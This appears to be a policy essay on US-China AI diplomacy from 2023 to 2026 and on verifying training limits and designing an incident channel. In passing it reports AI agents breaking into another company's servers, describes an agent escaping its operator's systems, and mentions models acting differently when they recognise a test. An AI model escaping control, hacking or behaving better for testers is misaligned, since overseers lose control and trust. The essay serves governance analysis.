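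Whether talk of a race can be self-fulfilling also depends on the game. It can be in a stag hunt. With the numbers in the table, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival has a 60% chance of doing so, but it should race if belligerent speeches lower that estimate to 40%. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries race whatever they say. In chicken, a government might boast about racing to make the other give way, and could then find it humiliating to back down.

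Public statements can also change the game. A president who says that whoever wins AI wins everything is telling Beijing that A is enormous. If Chinese leaders believe him, they have more reason to race, and if they also hear him dismiss the dangers, they have less reason to expect American restraint. American speeches may not have caused China to speed up, since Beijing was investing heavily in AI anyway and chip controls probably influence it more than words do. But the US government can't learn much about whether China would accept limits while it is telling China that accepting them means losing.

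## What talks with China have produced since 2023

The obvious way to find out what China would accept is to ask it. Britain invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the invitation started an argument that continues today.

### The argument over Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. A rule isn't global if it leaves out one of the two countries with the most capable models, and a Chinese model that helps someone make a pathogen is as dangerous to Britain as an American one that does. Talks can be useful even when they produce no rule, because officials learn what the other side fears and whom to call when something goes wrong.

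Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She thought Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control and that Britain should work with its allies instead. Then and later, critics of including China have made four arguments. The first is that including China lends legitimacy to a government that uses AI to watch its own people. The second is the risk of espionage, a sensitive subject that autumn because newspapers had just reported the arrest of a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China (prosecutors dropped the case in 2025). The third is that China could drag out talks and catch up while others wait for an agreement. The fourth is that an agreement that needs China's signature may be weaker than one that democracies write among themselves.

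China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley Park summit, and Alibaba and Tencent also attended. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control as well as misuse. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met the leading companies and agreed that governments should help test new models before release, but China was not part of that agreement.

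Sunak's compromise dealt with most of the worry about espionage. China joined only the public declaration, which contained nothing worth stealing, and not the arrangements for testing unreleased models, which might have exposed secrets. Even with China as a signatory, the declaration was more direct about catastrophic risk than some later ones.

The 2023 Bletchley Declaration was not binding. Its most durable result was a scientific review of AI risks, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, and China nominated an expert to the panel that advised on it. The report gives China and other governments a common account of the evidence, though none of them has to act on it.

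### Geneva and Seoul, 2024

Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. In Geneva on May 14, 2024, officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese team led by the foreign ministry. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, mainly the chip controls. The governments issued no joint statement, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

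The Geneva talks are weak evidence that talking with China is useful, but they don't support the worry about stalling. Talks stall a government only if it puts off measures it would otherwise take. The Biden administration put off very little, and it tightened its chip controls again that December.

A week after the Geneva talks, South Korea and Britain hosted the second AI summit in Seoul. China stayed out of the leaders' session and attended the ministers' session, but did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the EU supported. China gave no detailed public reason for not signing. In the statement, the ministers described dangerous capabilities in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration had, including a model's ability to evade human oversight or copy itself. They also promised to work on thresholds beyond which a risk would be severe. Zhipu, a Chinese developer,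 signed the company commitments in Seoul.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

The most valuable result of the Biden years came on November 16, 2024, in Lima, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the one-sentence statement in their own accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise, and American officials had been asking China to match it.

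The sentence the leaders affirmed doesn't cover AI that detects incoming missiles, chooses targets or advises a president with ten minutes to decide, and neither side can check what the other does. Both governments probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, describes it as an agreement restricting AI control over nuclear weapons systems, which is broader than the sentence itself. But the proposal sensibly uses it as a precedent for a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals.

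In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a set of principles at a conference on military AI in Seoul, but China did not. Two months later, China accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons in a meeting between the Chinese and American leaders. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that China prefers a narrow promise exchanged directly with the United States to a long text written by many governments.

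### Paris and New Delhi

China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit in February 2025 and signed the declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused to sign, in keeping with Vance's speech there. Britain, which had insisted on inviting China to the first summit, also refused, because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little on national security.

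In New Delhi a year later, China, the United States, Britain and more than 80 other countries supported the final declaration. It called for trustworthy AI and wide access to it, and relied on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI altogether.

| Meeting | China | United States | Main content of the text |
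|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Shared concern about frontier risks |
| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Seoul, military AI, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Principles for military use |
| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Refused | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Access to AI, voluntary cooperation |

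The table gives some support to the argument about weaker texts. China did not join either 2024 text, and both were more specific than the later ones from Paris and New Delhi. But China's participation doesn't explain why those later texts contained so little about severe risks. The hosts, France and India, chose to emphasise investment, access and development, and the American government had turned against international AI rules. A summit without China in 2025 or 2026 would probably have produced much the same text.

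China's signatures are also weak evidence of restraint, because none of the three declarations it signed required a Chinese company to do anything. The signatures show that China will usually attend talks when invited, which matters for a later negotiation, but not that it would accept a limit.

### Two organisations, each without the other side

Democracies tried cooperating without China in the network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya. The institutes have tested models together, compared their methods and measured how much results change with the language or setup of a test. Such work is easier among countries that trust each other with details. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name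 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Leaving China out has hindered the network less than might be expected, because the institutes can download the best Chinese models. Britain and the United States didn't need Beijing's permission to test Kimi K3. They would need Chinese help to learn about closed Chinese models or what Chinese developers do with models before release. The danger of AI building its own successors would appear there first, so China's exclusion may become a bigger problem.

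China has also set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and China launched it a year later. Chinese officials said it would share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules and technical standards. Its members are governments, whereas the network's are technical institutes, and it focuses mainly on access to AI. It is only a few months old and has no safety record to judge yet.

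The new organisation weakens the argument about legitimacy. China doesn't need a British or American invitation to look like a responsible AI power, and leaving it out of Western meetings gives it a reason to hold its own meetings. Still, Beijing has wanted a larger role in writing international rules for years, and might have founded the organisation even if the network had let China join.

Both governments also use the United Nations to signal their positions on AI. In 2024 each supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI, but in February 2026 the United States voted against the members proposed for a UN scientific panel on AI. China presents the UN as the proper place for AI governance, and it risks little by doing so while the United States is opposed.

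### Talks between scientists

Unofficial dialogue has gone further than governments in naming what AI must never do. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began near Oxford in October 2023. Its regular participants include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the Tsinghua scientists who have warned of extinction. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

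- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Participants at a meeting in Venice that September also proposed emergency preparedness and research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to require developers to provide convincing evidence that their systems are safe before deploying them.

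The dialogues' effect on policy is hard to trace. The clearest possible example is the 2025 framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, whose "red lines" cover several of the same dangers. Chinese participants in the dialogues also helped create China's AI safety association. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the Venice statement, so the statement has at least reached people who write proposals for Chinese policy. But Western companies' safety frameworks also influenced this Chinese work, and no binding Chinese rule contains any of the red lines.

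Companies in both countries have meanwhile moved closer to the red lines that scientists agreed on. Z.ai wants its next model to train itself, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. The red lines don't stop a developer who has a commercial reason to cross them. They are more useful as a draft, already signed by Chinese scientists, that governments can use later.

Other unofficial talks are less public. The *Financial Times* reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have discussed military AI since 2019. These discussions may have prepared officials for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but nobody has shown publicly that they did.

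Singapore brings scientists from both countries together to agree on research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that some safety advances give hardly any competitive edge, and compares sharing them to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. For general methods, such as how to tell whether a model is behaving differently because it recognises a test, this is a fair answer to the espionage argument. It is less convincing for a list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards, because an attacker could use them directly.

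### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, the first visit by an American president in almost nine years. The mood beforehand was poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed new American sanctions on Chinese companies and a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

That accusation is relevant to the espionage argument because China has little need to spy at summits if it can obtain American AI through companies' own services, stolen files or hired staff. No publicly known theft of AI secrets has been traced to the summits or official talks since 2023, though successful spying often stays secret.

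The leaders agreed to build what both governments called a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, a result she called "a mutually useful ambiguity."

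Trump's visit to Beijing mostly prepared for later talks on AI. Fudan University said it helped bring the subject into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue between the two countries. The American specialists in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were more reserved about the new channels for consultation, and the forum's editors described the channels' promise as uncertain. The two governments did not announce an AI dialogue with a date for its next meeting until four months later.

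### Washington in September

The first exchange on AI took place during trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on September 20. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in one line at the end. On September 24, China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to ifeng's *Ministry of Commerce: China and the US Held Their First Dialogue on AI* (2026).

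Before the summit, Trump expected no moves to put guardrails around AI, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But after Xi's state visit ended on September 25, both governments announced a standing dialogue and an incident channel.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the American and Chinese texts, which differ slightly. The American text says the countries "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026," while the Chinese text says they agreed to establish it, with the next exchange "in November 2026." Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, so neither text commits either country to negotiate limits.

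The two sides also disagree about what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence," or SI, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that an ordinary hacking agent isn't superintelligent and so falls outside a channel for "SI incidents."

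Both texts also leave out more important details. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The announcements did not explain how the two arrangements would divide responsibility for an AI incident involving the armed forces.

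Trump then played down what he had agreed to, saying on September 29 that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry had said the day before that China was willing to keep talking through the AI dialogue, Xinhua reported.

A reporter at the same briefing asked Guo whether China was changing its position on AI governance. China had long favoured a broad, multilateral approach, while Washington wanted a narrower one limited to safety and warnings between particular parties, and the new arrangement looked more like the American idea. Sputnik's *Chinese Foreign Ministry on the China-US AI Dialogue Mechanism* (2026) reports that Guo did not answer directly and repeated that the UN should be the main channel. The question was fair, because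 China agreed to the incident channel, a narrow bilateral arrangement, without getting Washington to endorse the UN or its new organisation.

### Shenzhen in November

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sharing these practices would go well beyond exchanging views on risks and benefits, and would bring Chinese and American officials closer to the technical details that Britain kept out of the general discussion at Bletchley.

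Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific countries. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails." He added that they "didn't get into the definition," as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. The same day he said he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulation to control or suppress SI.

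"Minimum guardrails" therefore has no agreed meaning. It could mean the incident channel, testing before release or the rules each country already has. The phrase is still a change from September, when Trump wanted no guardrails and then rejected joint governance. He now accepts in principle that some limits would benefit both countries, and American negotiators can quote him.

The promise about military AI is more specific, but the public has only the American account of its wording. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

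The broad version would cover drones that pick their own targets, as some do in Ukraine, but the narrow one probably would not, since one drone strike isn't a major operation. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, approves a list of targets the day before, or watches a screen with a few seconds to object. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

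Xinhua's report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions neither the military promise nor the guardrails. In it, Xi asks for coordination against the security risks of AI and for AI that "always remains under human control." That could include weapons, but he doesn't say so. The term "super intelligence" appears only in the summary of Trump's remarks.

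| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "Established," next exchange by November | Agreed to establish it, next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails (November) | "At least minimum guardrails," undefined | Not mentioned |
| Military AI (November) | Humans involved in military decisions | Not mentioned; AI under human control in general |

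Until Beijing confirms the Shenzhen promise, it is much weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement from Lima, which both governments published. A Chinese general who broke the Shenzhen promise could truthfully say that his government had never announced it. Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, so China's silence doesn't mean that Xi refused.

### Whether the dialogue met

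Both governments had set the next exchange for November, but there is no public sign that a separate session took place. On October 8, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *When Will the First Meeting of the China-US AI Dialogue Be Held?*. On November 10, Bessent said that the two countries were still setting up the dialogue (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). Bessent did not mention a session in his interview after Shenzhen, and neither did Xinhua in its report of the meeting.

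If the leaders' own conversation on November 19 counts as the promised exchange, the governments met their deadline, but they seem to have missed it if the dialogue means officials and experts working through an agenda. A delay of a few weeks would matter little by itself, but the 2024 Geneva meeting was also supposed to be the start of continuing talks. A date, a named head of each delegation and a second meeting would now be useful evidence of a lasting dialogue.

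One advantage of the dialogue over the Geneva talks is that Bessent and He Lifeng already meet regularly and report to their leaders, whereas Geneva was a separate event that either side could let lapse. Experts have also suggested tasks for it, and China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a Brookings discussion of practical steps in October. The disadvantage is that it is run by trade officials, who know tariffs better than AI and have other things to bargain about.

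### Chips, trade and Taiwan

The United States and China quarrelled over chips in Geneva and again in Shenzhen. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The United States had just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. China News Service (2026) reported that Mao Ning, asked about the agreement on November 16, objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" but said the two sides were still in contact about the summit.

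China did not cancel the meeting, so tighter controls and safety talks can evidently go on at the same time. Some supporters of talks fear that every new chip rule will end them, and some supporters of chip controls fear that talks will lead to concessions, but neither happened in November. However, the dialogue had not required China to give up anything significant. Limits on frontier development would be a larger request, and Beijing could reasonably ask for relief from the controls in return.

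Chips may also be a weaker incentive than Washington assumes. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they built up domestic suppliers. If China is prepared to do without American chips it is allowed to buy, an offer of slightly better ones might not persuade it to show much restraint.

Because the same officials handle trade and AI, a breakdown over soybeans or minerals could also stop the AI talks. In September the leaders extended their tariff truce by two months, to January 2027, but they have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. They also disagree over rare earths, metals whose export China restricts. Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, reported that Greer was pressing Beijing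 on rare earths and farm purchases a week before Bessent's speech.

The greater danger is that the two sides could trade an AI promise for a promise on Taiwan. Trump has called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip," and a White House review was holding up a package worth more than $14 billion in September, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank. Xinhua reported that in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to keep doing the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks, and that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. No public evidence shows that either side made such a trade.

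China has, however, stopped talks on other dangers to punish the United States for supporting Taiwan. It suspended talks on climate change and cancelled military ones in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. If the White House releases the $14 billion arms package, Beijing could easily suspend the AI dialogue next, and perhaps the incident channel too.

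Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting this year. AsiaOne expects the tariff cuts and the truce to be settled there. The meeting is also the next chance for China to confirm the promise about military AI, and for both governments to say when they will hold their AI dialogue.

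## Which commitments rivals can accept and check

The talks have so far produced promises that require little of either government. People who say that no agreement could bind China are thinking of more demanding promises, such as a limit on training. A government can accept even these without trusting its rival if the rival would gain little by cheating, or if the government would discover the cheating early enough to respond.

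Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sorted possible agreements by how well states could check them. They judged that governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. Governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious work. Rules on AI in weapons were the hardest to verify, with only limited checks possible even then. The claim that nothing could bind China is therefore too broad, but it holds for several of the agreements that would matter most today.

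### What a cheater would gain

| Commitment | What each side gives up | What a cheater gains | What would expose it | How the other side could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Some secrecy | Avoids embarrassment | Victims speak up, or the damage spreads | Demand an explanation, share less |
| Shared testing methods | A little know-how | Methods for free | Nothing useful comes back | Stop sharing |
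| Bans on particular misuse | Weapons few governments admit to wanting | A secret weapon | Spies, defectors or an attack | Sanctions, better defences |
| Human control of weapons | Speed in battle | Faster weapons | Possibly nothing before a war | Drop its own restriction |
| Limit on large training runs | The most capable models | Months of progress | Chips, power use, buildings, staff | Restart its own training |
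| Joint slowdown | Time and revenue | The lead, or a larger one | The same signs, and surprisingly good models | Resume at full speed |

The rows run roughly from the commitments that require a country to give up the least to those that require it to give up the most. Cheating does not get steadily harder to detect down the table, because a huge training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity, while removing a person from a weapon's controls may need only a software update.

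The Shenzhen promise on military AI is hard to check, whichever of Bessent's two wordings is right, because a drone that waits for someone's approval looks the same as one that doesn't. An army could keep the promise in peacetime and break it on the first day of a war. Its opponent could respond only by letting its own weapons act without approval, and would probably prepare to do so in advance. Such promises work best where neither side wants to break them, as with human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

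An exchange of testing methods is largely self-enforcing. If one country takes methods and shares none in return, the other can stop sharing and will have lost only what it already handed over.

### The Security Council proposals

Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026. According to Roytburg, Amodei wanted to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. He said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, but nobody outside the company can enforce that promise.

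The timing was poor, since Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The Security Council is also an awkward place to enforce rules on the two leading AI powers, because both have a veto.

Amodei would start with the promise that is easiest to sign, a ban on AI-made biological weapons, but it is one of the hardest to check. It would make sense to start instead with an alert system, which is much easier to set up and which Washington and Beijing agreed to two days after he spoke.

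The ban would also add little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids countries to develop such weapons by any method, and the United States and China both belong to it. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

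This is a bad precedent for any ban that relies on good faith. It is less relevant to limits on training, because the thousands of scarce chips needed to train a frontier model are harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine plant. But using a finished model to design a pathogen takes very little computing power, so the precedent still applies to misuse.

A more useful promise would cover what companies do. Each government could require its developers to test models for help with biological weapons and to block that help. The other government could download and test open-weight models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and test closed ones through their public services. If a model failed, the government that tested it could publish the results and keep the model out of its own market. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements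 on AI* that testing public products reveals nothing about models a developer uses only internally, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and show them better behaviour.

### Designing an incident channel

The official accounts of the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September leave out details such an arrangement needs. Both versions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, describe it in a single sentence, with no trigger, reporting office or deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Washington had kept chip export controls out of its proposal. That was sensible, since a warning system shouldn't depend on how a trade dispute is going.

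The first thing to settle is what counts as an incident. A definition based on events would avoid any argument about whether a system is "superintelligent." Three events would be a reasonable start:

- An AI agent has broken out of its operator's systems and may have reached computers in another country.
- An AI system is attacking essential services, and the other government might be blamed or might blame the sender.
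- Someone has stolen the trained parameters of a closed frontier model.

The July break-in would probably have met the first test, because Hugging Face serves developers worldwide. A worrying evaluation result or a new jailbreak would not count. Those belong in the ordinary dialogue, because sending them as alerts would teach officials to ignore the channel.

Companies will usually know about an incident before their governments do, so the channel depends on domestic reporting rules. A runaway agent could cross many borders in the 15 days that California allows for reporting, or even in New York's 72 hours. Each country needs a rule that makes companies call a duty office within hours. The office also needs permission to send a first warning without waiting for a minister, because officials in either capital may hesitate to give a rival bad news.

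A possible timetable would give the company four hours after it confirms the incident and the government two more hours. A fuller report could follow within three days and a joint review within a month. The first message needs to cover only what the system is doing, what it threatens, whether the sender's government launched it, and how to stop it.

Either side would have to disclose that the agent is still running and which addresses it is attacking from, but could withhold the company's name, the model's parameters and training methods, and any security flaw that the other doesn't need to know about to defend itself. At a discussion that China Daily covered in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested a looser start, with "selective sharing" of limited information, including talks about incidents that are already public. This would let both sides practise before they have to share anything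 sensitive.

False alarms will be common, because early information about a hack is often wrong. The sender should therefore state how confident it is in each warning and be able to withdraw the warning without penalty. Both governments should also agree that a warning is not an admission of fault. A government could abuse this by launching an attack and calling it an accident, although a second accident of the same kind would be hard to believe. The receiver must stay free to defend itself and ask for evidence such as activity logs.

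A government that stays silent about an incident avoids some embarrassment, but victims often disclose it themselves, as Hugging Face did. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a host government fails to report a company's violation of an agreement, others could take its silence as a sign that it was involved. The same reasoning could apply to incidents, which would give governments a reason to report them early.

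### What the 1963 hotline can teach

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In 1963 the two countries set up a direct teleprinter link, which operators tested around the clock, and in the 1967 Middle East war the two sides used it to explain what their navies were doing. The hotline shows that enemies can keep a line open for decades while agreeing on very little else. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

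The hotline joined the two leaders who commanded the missiles, but in an AI incident neither leader may know whose system is responsible. China may also not answer in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between technical offices might survive a political crisis better than one between ministers, but nobody has tested that.

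### How to check a limit on training

A limit on large training runs would be much more valuable than a channel, and much harder to verify. Baker and colleagues break the task into four questions:

1. Did the declared chips do the work their owner declared?
2. Did that work comply with the rule?
3. Did those chips do anything else?
4. Does anyone have large numbers of chips that they haven't declared?

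A cheater needs to escape detection on only one of these, and will choose the one with the weakest checks.

The search for undeclared chips can start with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. China's own chip factories are a growing exception, and counting their output would require Beijing's cooperation.

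Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In the one analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image-classifying program recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, but missed all the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 1,000 chips has coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records can help, since a data centre uses a steady amount of power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, and the records are available only if the local utility hands them over.

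Satellites are a fairly good check on a high limit on training compute but almost useless for a low one. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would reach the lowest threshold in three days and the highest in about eight years. But a site with 100,000 chips would reach the highest in less than ten months.

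Deliberate hiding makes verification harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they can't rule it out. Trade data suggest that about that many may already have been smuggled into China through Malaysia. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so a government would have to keep lowering the limit towards sizes that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues accept that no such limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the frontier while countries prepare defences.

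Inspectors can check declared sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and isn't continuous. Inspectors can count chips and look for hidden rooms, but they can't see what the chips are computing.

### Devices that show what chips are doing

To find out what a chip computes, inspectors need either security features inside it or devices attached to it. The security features could keep a tamper-resistant log of the chip's work, which inspectors could check without seeing the company's secrets. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced some of the necessary features, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable.

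Each country would also have to trust the other's chipmakers, and such trust is scarce. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shut-off functions, which Nvidia denied.

Separate devices avoid some of this problem. Network taps could record the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure their power use. A small computing centre that both countries had secured could then rerun samples of the declared work and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would need far fewer devices than monitoring each chip. The method isn't designed to find undeclared chips.

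These methods need years of engineering, and very little money has gone into them. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, enough to buy about 140 advanced chips at $30,000 each. Enforcing export controls could provide a trial for verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks such as video inspections of data centres and audits of cloud providers could help enforce export controls now and wider AI agreements later. Chinese buyers of licensed H200 chips could be the first to accept these checks, though Beijing might call them spying unless American data centres accepted similar ones.

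| Method | What it can show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who owns chips, and roughly how many are missing | Usable, with gaps |
| Satellite and power data | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Usable |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Usable, labour-intensive |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, false declarations | Usable, reliability unclear |
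| Network taps and power sensors | Whether declared work matches what chips did | Needs development |
| Security features inside chips | What the chips ran | Needs development |

### People who might talk

Large projects have many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centres. An agreement could guarantee staff regular private meetings with inspectors, reward whistleblowers, and allow staff to disclose only violations.

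Whistleblowers are a useful supplement to other checks because a cheater has to worry about them whatever else it hides, but their value is easy to overrate. The Soviet weapons programme had far more staff than a secret AI project would, and it still took about 15 years for a senior insider to defect. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret project today would risk prison. AI is also taking over much of the research, so a future project may need far fewer people.

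### What inspectors achieved under the INF Treaty

The best precedent for intrusive checks is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice, and kept a continuous watch outside one factory in each country for 13 years. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles made such treaties possible. Few people in 1980 would have expected the Soviet Union to accept American inspectors at a missile plant, so we should be cautious about saying what China will never accept.

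Limits on missiles were easier to verify than limits on chips would be. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding even one proved cheating. Chips are legal, and the same chips can forecast the weather or train a banned model. An inspector therefore has to learn what they are running, which is what the company most wants to protect. The treaty also didn't last. Its inspections ended in 2001, and the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

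### A detection example

Suppose a country secretly builds a site for a banned training run. Over a year, chip records have a 50% chance of exposing it, satellite and power data 40%, and whistleblowers 30%. These figures are made up for illustration.

If the three checks are independent, the probability that all of them miss the site is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. Together they have a 79% chance of detecting it, although no single check has more than a 50% chance.

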